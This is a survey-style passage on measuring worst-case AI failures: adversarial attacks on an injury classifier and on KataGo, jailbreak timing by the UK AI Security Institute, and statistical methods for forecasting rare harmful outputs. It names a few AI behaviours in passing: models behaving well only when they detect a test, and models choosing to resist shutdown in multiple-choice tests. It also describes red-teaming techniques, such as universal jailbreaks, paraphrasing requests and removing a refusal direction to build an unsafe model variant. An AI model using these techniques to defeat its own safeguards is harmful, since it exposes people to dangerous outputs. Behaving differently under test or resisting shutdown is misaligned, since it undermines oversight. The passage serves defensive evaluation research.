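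Developers can also attack their own systems. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues did this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They used a language model that continued a short story by one sentence and a classifier that blocked any continuation in which a character got hurt. Blocking a harmless sentence did little damage because the language model could write another. The researchers therefore set the classifier to block anything it rated more than about 0.2% likely to describe an injury. It rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers found the resulting stories almost as good as unfiltered ones.

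Ziegler and colleagues then trained the classifier on three rounds of attacks. First, contractors wrote injurious sentences that the classifier accepted. Next, another language model paraphrased these sentences. Finally, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate of injury. The table compares the classifier before and after all three rounds.

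| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time for a contractor to fool it by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Contractors needed about twice as long to fool the retrained classifier, which looked like a clear gain. The random sample showed no improvement, but it contained so few failures that it was unlikely to show one.

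A few months later, a Redwood researcher used the same tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10% and let it through. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research reports that finding this failure took about 40 minutes and admits that the tone of its first announcement was too positive.

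The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as a remark implying that somebody had been killed the day before. They had been told to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which encouraged them to make the injury barely recognisable. The average of 26 minutes was therefore the time it took to find a borderline failure. Redwood Research also suspects that the classifier had learned to recognise signs that a sentence was written with the tool, which would slow down the contractors without making the classifier better at detecting injuries.

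Redwood Research doesn't conclude that adversarial training cannot work. The classifier was small, and the researchers updated it only once while collecting examples with the tool. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to find new tricks instead of repeating old ones. This is a fair defence of the method, but the original measurement had still suggested progress while flagrant failures remained easy to find.

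### Exploitability in Go

In the board game Go, the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, whereas people can disagree about whether a sentence describes an injury. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

These rules allow an exact definition of the worst case. Let $u(\pi',\pi)$ be the share of games that an opponent $\pi'$ wins against a fixed strategy $\pi$, and let $v$ be the share that a perfect player would win against another perfect player. The exploitability of $\pi$ is

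$$\max_{\pi'}\;u(\pi',\pi)-v$$

If the players take each colour equally often and draws are impossible, $v$ is one half. Exploitability then runs from 0, for a strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time, to 0.5, for one that some opponent always beats. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nobody can calculate the maximum. Researchers instead train an opponent and use its win rate to set a lower limit on exploitability. A win rate of 97% means that exploitability is at least 0.47, but a win rate of 10% leaves the whole range possible, because a better opponent may exist.

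In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then searches ahead from those moves, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

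KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their program against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the program's own moves as training data so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. During search, the program could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's parameters. Training started against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the program began to win.

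Their first program won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. It won by getting KataGo to pass at the wrong moment. A game ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules gave KataGo no points for an area that still contained enemy stones, however hopeless their position. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the rules the tester adopts. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, so the result could look like a technicality, but KataGo had trained under the same scoring rules.

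Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The first program lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained a second program against the restricted KataGo, and this program won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It also won 97.3% of games against KataGo without the restriction.

The second program uses a cyclic attack, which gets KataGo to build a chain of stones that closes into a ring around a small enemy group. The program then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. More search helps KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

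The program that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the cyclic attack from the program's game records and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. As far as Wang and colleagues know, Go players had used KataGo since 2019 without discovering this weakness. Years of use by strong players were therefore poor evidence that it had no such flaw.

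### How each defence failed

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own.

In one defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo to resist an attacking program and training the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this made large rings hard to judge. The new program uses a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant points on the board.

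The table shows the attackers' win rates against each defence, first for an existing attack and then for one trained against that defence. The last column shows the computing used to train the new attacker and the programs it was developed from, as a share of the computing used to train the defended program.

| Defence | Old attack | New attack | KataGo's visits in the new attack | Attacker's computing |
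|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early passing | 0% | 95.7% | 4,096 | 10–14% |
| Practice on cyclic positions, May 2023 | 0% | 47% | 4,096 | 13% |
| More practice, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 4,096 | 13% |
| Practice on newer attacks as well, May 2024 | – | 75% | 4,096 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | under 5% | 59% | 4,096 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 | 467% |

Every defence worked well against the attack its designers already knew but lost many games to a new attacker. The last figure in the table makes the attack look as if it needs a lot of computing only because the transformer program was trained briefly. Adapting the existing cyclic attack to that program took less computing than training the program.

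More search reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. At 65,536 visits, the new attackers won 27% of games against the December 2023 version, 56% against the May 2024 version and 42% against the version with nine rounds of training.

The December 2023 version also lost 91% of games, at 512 visits, to an attack that did not involve cyclic positions, and its practice on such positions did not protect it. KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit. It then needed to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made that move illegal.

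Most of the other successful attacks were cyclic, which is more surprising because KataGo had practised against this kind of attack. The new rings differed from the practised ones in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, since the answer is always to capture the small group inside before the ring is captured. KataGo's network seems to have learned to handle the particular rings it had practised on without learning to recognise the danger in general.

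The design of the nine rounds probably made this worse, because in each round the defended program practised against only one attacker with one style of play. Finding a new attack took much longer than learning to resist it, and the attackers used 18 times as much computing as the defender over all nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues then used 5% as much computing as the defence to train a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It also learned a cyclic attack, and won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits.

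The transformer's failure shows that convolutional networks are not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is also to blame, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn to exploit its own mistakes. They did not test this explanation.

Hardening did make attacks more expensive. Tseng and colleagues measure this by the least computing needed to train an opponent that wins a chosen share of games. For a share of one half, the measure is

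$$\min\left\{\mathrm{compute}(\pi') : u(\pi',\pi)\geq\tfrac{1}{2}\right\}$$

Any successful attack gives an upper limit on this quantity. The original cyclic attack took about 2,200 days on one graphics processor and won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits. The attack on the May 2024 version took about 3,700 days and won 75%, and the one on the program with nine rounds of training took about 7,300 days and won 59%. The separate attacker that did well at 512 visits won only 4% of games at 4,096. These are real gains, although a more efficient attack could reduce them.

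After nine rounds of training, the program was also weaker than the undefended KataGo from which it had started, losing 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might make KataGo too expensive to exploit. The later results neither confirm nor exclude this, but the May 2024 version had been trained against cyclic attacks for more than twice as long as the May 2023 version and still lost more often to its newest attacker.

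Measuring how much computing an attack takes can also make a defence look better than it is, because people can carry out some of these attacks by hand. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose a second standard, human robustness. A program fails it if an all-knowing observer could pick a moment to hand the game to a person of ordinary skill, who would then do consistently and substantially better than the program. None of the defended programs passed, because an amateur who took over before the ring closed could have saved the game.

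### Hours of expert work

For language models, testers often report how long experts needed to get past the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, which works on many harmful requests and gets answers about as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. For requests related to biological weapons, they needed 10 minutes with the earlier system and more than 7 hours with the later one. They have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested.

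The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That claims too much for a comparison of two systems on one kind of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives examples of how widely the times vary. Davies leads the institute's red team, which attacks systems to test them. One model took his team about 5 hours on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. On biological requests, recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. An attacker who can choose the system or the subject needs only the shortest of these times.

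A single time to success also depends on luck. Suppose experts have the same chance of success in every minute of work, no matter how long they have already tried. The times for two equally secure systems would then differ by a factor of 42 or more about 5% of the time, and the true ratio between the later and earlier systems could plausibly be anything from about 1 to 1,600. Experts learn as they go, so luck probably matters less than this. The earlier system also fell to a publicly known attack, while the later one required a new attack. This is separate evidence that the later system was harder to break, but how much harder is much less certain.

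The hours also don't count all the work behind an attack. By the time of his talk, Davies's team had worked on jailbreaks for two years and had developed techniques that a newcomer would lack. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. But once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can repeat it in minutes until the company fixes the weakness.

The figures also leave out the chance that a company will detect and ban a user who sends many suspicious prompts, which could stop an outsider long before the seventh hour. The test measures whether the model complies, and the institute warns that this doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers.

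Davies himself calls the time needed "a pretty rough metric", but it is useful for comparing safeguards when the same team applies the same standard of success. For example, it has helped to show that the best-defended systems resist attacks mainly because of the effort companies put into safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that a model's score on hard science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attacks. Similarly, KataGo's superhuman play at Go did not protect it from a weak opponent.

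The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports a more recent figure of about six hours, the time Davies's team needed to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The seven-hour figure was for a different subject, so comparing the two doesn't show whether safeguards had become weaker or stronger.

So far the institute has measured only how long its attacks took to succeed, and each success showed that the system could not withstand all attacks. If its experts give up on a system after 100 hours, they will have shown only that one team failed for 100 hours with the tools it had. Another team might succeed in the next hour, or in ten minutes with a better idea.

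## Statistical estimates of rare failures

When experts fail to break a system, nobody learns how likely it is to fail later. Random tests can give such a number, provided that future inputs resemble the tested ones. If a system fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

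$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate, and a million give about 3 in a million. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail 3,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure. As Carlini and colleagues pointed out, a million tests would almost certainly miss a failure that rare. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test than whether the system passed.

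### Extending the tail to deployment scale

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 999 times and harmful instructions the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query $x$, written $p(x)$, as the chance that it produces a particular behaviour. A model may pass a single test on each of two queries even if their elicitation probabilities are one in a thousand and one in a billion. A tester who can measure these probabilities can tell how close the model came to failing on each query.

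A deployed model receives far more queries than a tester can try, and some will have higher elicitation probabilities than any query in the test. To forecast these, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with the probability and has no upper or lower limit. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to them:

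$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

The slope $a$ is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}$$

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions, whatever distribution the values came from. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a high score $z$ is

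$$1-\exp\left(-e^{-(z-\mu)/\beta}\right)\approx e^{-(z-\mu)/\beta}$$

where $\mu$ and $\beta$ are constants. The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in $z$. Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel family over the other two because of an analogy. A language model's error falls in a regular way as developers train it for longer, and taking the best of ever more queries resembles further training. This is plausible, but it isn't a proof, and they suggest that later work should check which family fits each case.

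In a made-up example of the forecast, a tester tries 1,000 queries and, for simplicity, draws the line through two points instead of ten.

| Share of queries that exceed it | Score | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.53 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.83 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

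The score rises by 0.69 each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the tester asked each query once, the model would almost certainly pass the whole test. Yet a deployment with 100,000 queries should contain about one query that produces the harmful answer one time in ten. The forecast depends heavily on the highest test results, which are partly due to luck. If the second measured value had been 1 in 100,000, the last forecast would have been about 1 in 90.

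Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Anthropic's Claude model without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers fitted the line to 100 to 1,000 of these queries and made forecasts for much larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared these forecasts with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

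| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. Forecasts that are too low give a developer false confidence, and the line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

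These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it, because a program can calculate that without generating any answers. A real attacker would accept any wording. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. The average error for the highest elicitation probability was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest value in the test would remain the highest gave an error of 0.47. This test was easier in one respect, because a few hundred samples per query can't measure the tiny probabilities that caused the largest errors elsewhere.

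None of the forecasts reached more than about three powers of ten beyond the test. Extending the line from 1,000 queries to a billion would require six. Jones and colleagues think the method could do this, but they could not check without generating the billion queries.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Measuring an elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many samples when harmful answers are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how often repetition matters by giving five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

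| Model | Most likely answer only | At least once in 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high. An automated judge, StrongREJECT, classified the answers as harmful or not. *A Coin Flip for Safety* audited jailbreaks and found that StrongREJECT produced many false positives. Here it had many chances to produce one, because each request was attempted 10,000 times. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes can distort their estimates.

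To avoid generating 10,000 answers for every query, they use importance sampling. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, let it write the answers, and then correct for the difference between the two versions. Let $P(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the real model gives answer $y$ to query $x$, and $U(y\mid x)$ the same probability for the unsafe version. Let $h(y)$ be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. With $k$ answers $y_i$ from the unsafe version, the estimate is

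$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i\mid x)}{U(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Suppose the unsafe version writes 500 answers, 250 of which are harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to write each harmful one. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the real model is then $250/(500\times 5{,}000)$, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the real model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

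To make the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction linked to refusal, which they partly remove from the activity while the model writes. Harmful answers stay rare if they remove too little, but removing too much produces answers that the real model would hardly ever give, so a few answers with very large weights largely determine the estimate. They therefore blend the unsafe version with the real model, or switch back to the real model after the first few words. A program chooses the settings using a tenth of the requests.

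The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the comparison left out every query for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. By the 3/n rule, the elicitation probability of such a query could be anything up to about 0.03%. Some published estimates are far smaller, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and ordinary sampling could not confirm them. An estimate can also be much too low if the real model gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely writes.

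Small changes in wording had large effects. Another language model, Grok-3, wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to disguise the requests. One paraphrase of a request about spreading xenophobia raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimated elicitation probability from 1 in 5,000 to 45%. The researchers checked the general pattern by ordinary sampling, collecting 100 answers to each query from Llama-3.1-8B. At least one answer was harmful for 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases.

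A developer therefore needs to know how elicitation probabilities vary across queries. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most $\tau$. The chance that $n$ independent queries all stay at or below $\tau$ is $F(\tau)^n$, so the chance that at least one exceeds it is

$$\Pr\left[\max_{1\leq i\leq n}p(x_i)>\tau\right]=1-F(\tau)^n$$

If one query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will exceed it is 63%. Angell and colleagues tested the formula on all 7,725 paraphrases. They randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set, which they used to estimate $F$, and treated the other 70% as the queries seen in deployment. They report that the predictions were reliable at several thresholds.

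The random split made this an easy test. Each request had 25 paraphrases, and on average seven or eight of them went into the evaluation set. The chance that all 25 went into the deployment set was about 1 in 7,500, so the "unseen" queries were almost all new wordings of requests the researchers had already measured. Keeping all versions of a request on the same side of the split would have tested whether the method works for new subjects.

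The formula also can't forecast a value higher than any in the evaluation set, because Angell and colleagues did not extend the tail as Jones and colleagues had. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation queries exceeds a threshold, the estimated $F$ is 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any number of new queries. But the 3/n rule would still allow up to about 0.13% of queries to exceed it. At that rate, the chance of at least one in 5,400 new queries exceeding the threshold would be 99.9%. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using importance sampling for the measurements and extreme value theory for the extrapolation.

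### Estimating failures without an example

Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if it finds no failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had earlier looked for a method without this limitation. Their models always gave the most likely next token (a word or part of one), so the randomness came from the inputs, which were random strings of a particular type, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a chosen token. The researchers ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

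Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that led to the chosen token. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, used the model's internal values just before the output. It split the values from each run into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and the estimate was the share of these cases that would have produced the token. The method can therefore give a positive estimate even if no input in the sample produces the token.

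Importance sampling was more accurate, and all three methods beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still argue for continuing with methods that need no example, because some failures may be too hard to find. They imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input into a fixed-length code. Anyone could estimate the probability of a particular code by treating the codes as random, even though nobody could find an input that produces it.

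Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same test and found problems with both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens, because the two parts are not independent. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have for a deployed system.

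Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. A one-in-a-billion event could, for example, consist of nine steps that each have a one-in-ten probability. The method searches among the model's internal values and moves closer to the rare output at each step. Its estimates were less biased but varied more from token to token. The new method usually did better when the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, while quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates were penalised much more.

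The true probabilities in this test are uncertain too. A one-in-a-billion token should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has an error of roughly 48%. All the models had at most four layers, far fewer than commercial language models have. Parulekar and Liu also warn that the internal values their method finds may not correspond to any possible text, and that their estimates are not certified limits on harmful behaviour.

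Image researchers had a similar dispute in 2018 over a score called CLEVER. An attack that fools a classifier gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest harmful change, and CLEVER was meant to estimate a lower limit. If the correct class leads by $m$ points, and the lead shrinks by at most $G$ points per unit of change, the attacker must change the image by at least $m/G$. CLEVER calculates gradients at many random points near the image and uses extreme value theory to estimate $G$. With a lead of 10 points and a true $G$ of 20, the limit is 0.5. If the random points miss the steepest places and $G$ is estimated as 5, the estimated limit is 2, which is four times too large.

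Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that this can happen when a defence hides useful gradients without removing the errors. He objected to treating the CLEVER score as a guarantee, because "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the network's raw output scores, which avoids the vanishing gradients that the final conversion to probabilities can cause. It adds that CLEVER samples many points, which makes it likely to escape a small region of hidden gradients. It treats defences that round the input to fixed values as a separate case, because they have no usable gradient. The reply answers some examples of masking, but a method that is only likely to escape hidden gradients still doesn't provide a guarantee.

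### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The 3/n rule and the forecasts for unseen queries assume that future inputs come from the distribution that the tester sampled. Let $D$ be that distribution and $A$ the distribution of later inputs. If no input is more than $M$ times as likely under $A$ as under $D$, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim A}\left[\text{failure}\right]\leq M\,\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\text{failure}\right]$$

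If the failure rate is one in a billion and $M$ is 1,000, the later rate is at most one in a million. This limit is reassuring if people gradually change how they use a model. But an attacker who finds one query that works can send it every time. That query's share of the inputs could rise from one in a trillion to 100%, which would make the limit useless. For the same reason, the image classifiers trained to resist nearly all random changes still failed against attackers who searched for harmful ones.

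A forecast can miss a failure even without an attacker. Suppose one query in a million contains a phrase that makes the model comply nine times in ten, while all other queries follow the fitted line. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including the phrase, so the forecast would almost certainly not account for it. In a deployment with 100 million queries, the phrase would appear about 100 times.

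Jones and colleagues accept that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, but they did not test this. They argue that past queries should be representative of future ones for many kinds of risk, so developers can build tests from earlier use or a small trial release. They also suggest repeating the forecast on live data after release. This would help with gradual changes, but a new jailbreak could do serious harm before it appeared in enough queries to change the forecast. They add, fairly, that a search for failures can find ones too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones because it tries the wrong kind of attack.

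For models that might behave well only when they detect a test, Wu and Hilton suggest sampling from a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. If every input has a probability of at least $w$, and a model always gives the same output to the same input, a failure rate below $w$ means that no input causes a failure. But $w$ would be extremely small. The models in their experiments had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so if all inputs of 100 tokens were equally likely, each would have a probability of about $10^{-468}$, far below the $10^{-9}$ at which their experiments stopped.

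The forecasts are more dependable for ordinary use, where nobody is trying to make the model fail. Jones and colleagues tested this with 100,000 sets of instructions that a company might give a model, such as to act as a medical assistant. They measured how often the model chose a harmful option, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.15 on average, rising to about 1.5 when no instructions in the test had made the harmful option the more likely choice. The researchers point out that a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does in practice.

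An elicitation probability is also useful for estimating the risk from an attacker who repeats a known query, because the randomness then comes from the model rather than the choice of input. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the attacker has a 63% chance of success in 10,000 attempts. To keep that chance below 1%, a developer has to stop the attacker after about 100 attempts. The calculation does not hold if the attacker rewords the query.

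Forecasts can also help developers plan their own attacks. Jones and colleagues compared two models that write test queries, one cheap and one expensive, and used forecasts to predict which would find the more dangerous query for the same cost. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, while always choosing the model that won more often was right 54% of the time. The forecasts' accuracy was 79% when the two results differed by a factor of more than 100.

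## Attacks and failures in deployed systems

Most tests of worst-case behaviour assume an attacker who can compute gradients, submit thousands of inputs or spend days studying the defence. Records of real attacks are limited, but they suggest that tests often give attackers more access than they have in practice and allow fewer kinds of changes than they use.

### What phishers and spammers do

In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned 2 results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6.

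One security company's detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate real companies' websites to steal passwords. It uses several image classifiers, for example to recognise logos, and sends pages it can't classify confidently to human analysts. In July 2022 there were 9,174 such pages. Two researchers checked them by eye until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the classifiers, which took about 4,600 pages. The other pages they checked were hard to classify only because they looked unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

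| What the attacker did | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Duplicated forms or images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised the login wording | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

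Some pages combined several tricks. None of the tricks requires gradients or knowledge of the detector, and phishers have used some of them for decades against software that reads text in images. Many also far exceed the usual Lp limits. For example, deleting a logo changes many pixels by much more than 8 brightness steps.

The sample is a poor guide to how common sophisticated attacks are, because it contains only pages that left the detector unsure. If an attack had made the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, the page would never have reached the analysts. Reviewers working by eye could also have missed very small pixel changes. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't rule out that attackers used gradients, because the only sure way to find out is to ask them. On a poster about the work, they call for forensic methods that could settle the question.

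*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, but it credits this to earlier work by Apruzzese and offers no new observations.

Attackers may also have little use for gradients because the classifier is only one of their obstacles. Apruzzese and colleagues, including a co-author at Meta, describe four layers in Facebook's defence against spam. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer normally can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. An attack that needs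 thousands of quick attempts would probably fail at the first layer.

These layers could make Facebook's system much harder to defeat than a test of its content classifier would suggest, but extra components can also create weaknesses that such a test would miss. One attack targets the software that prepares images before classification, causing it to turn the attacker's picture into a different one. The classifier labels the new picture correctly, so its measured accuracy under attack would stay the same even though the whole system had failed.

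Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the records of a 2021 contest in which entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors by rewriting the code without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners sent 320 queries to the detectors, the third-placed entrant 608 and the fourth-placed team 9,982.

The winning attack used the fewest queries, but it took two people until the last day of the 42-day contest. That is up to 84 person-days of work, although they spent some of that time waiting to see how others did. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished in 12 days. The fourth-placed team probably automated its queries, which would have taken little effort. A limit on the attacker's budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester specifies what is being limited, such as queries or working time.

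Research rarely measures these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images in their experiments, 5% covered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20% tested a real system. In slides about the review, Apruzzese and colleagues add that only three papers gave a cost in dollars and none counted people's time.

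Some practitioners conclude that robust models are a low priority. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) treats the design of the surrounding system and its procedures as an effective defence, and gives separate guidance for cases where a robust model is worth pursuing. This approach is sensible for a company deciding how to spend its security budget today, but it is a weaker argument against worst-case testing because nobody can rule out more capable attackers in future, as Apruzzese and colleagues accept.

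### How much access outsiders have

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) examines how often outsiders have the white-box access that gradient attacks normally require. It draws on a survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry, about half of whom had models in production. Participants filled in an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions between April and July 2023, and 201 answered every question. They reported whether outsiders could reach the training data, obtain the model, submit inputs and see the outputs.

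Only 4.1% of respondents described a system that outsiders could attack with white-box access. The share open to attack rose to 34.6% when the attacker did not need to have the model. A further 25.1% described a system that gave outsiders no access to its data, model, inputs or outputs. Grosse and colleagues then compared the number of inputs an outsider could submit with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

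| Number of inputs | Participants who allow it | Attacks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% gave no answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is too generous in what it assumes attackers can do and recommend more work on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

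The mismatch is smaller than the table suggests. An attack that needs 1,000 inputs also works on systems that accept more, so at least 24.1% of participants allow enough inputs for it. Reducing the requirement to 100 would add only 4.8 percentage points. The figures support the complaint about white-box access much better than the complaint about queries.

Some attackers tamper with the training data instead of submitting altered inputs. In 13 of 16 papers on this kind of attack, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data. Fewer than 10.7% of participants took that share of their data from public sources, where outsiders might reach it. But 48.1% took a model from someone else and trained it further, and an attacker could have tampered with that model before they received it. A test that only alters inputs at random or by gradient search could easily miss such tampering.

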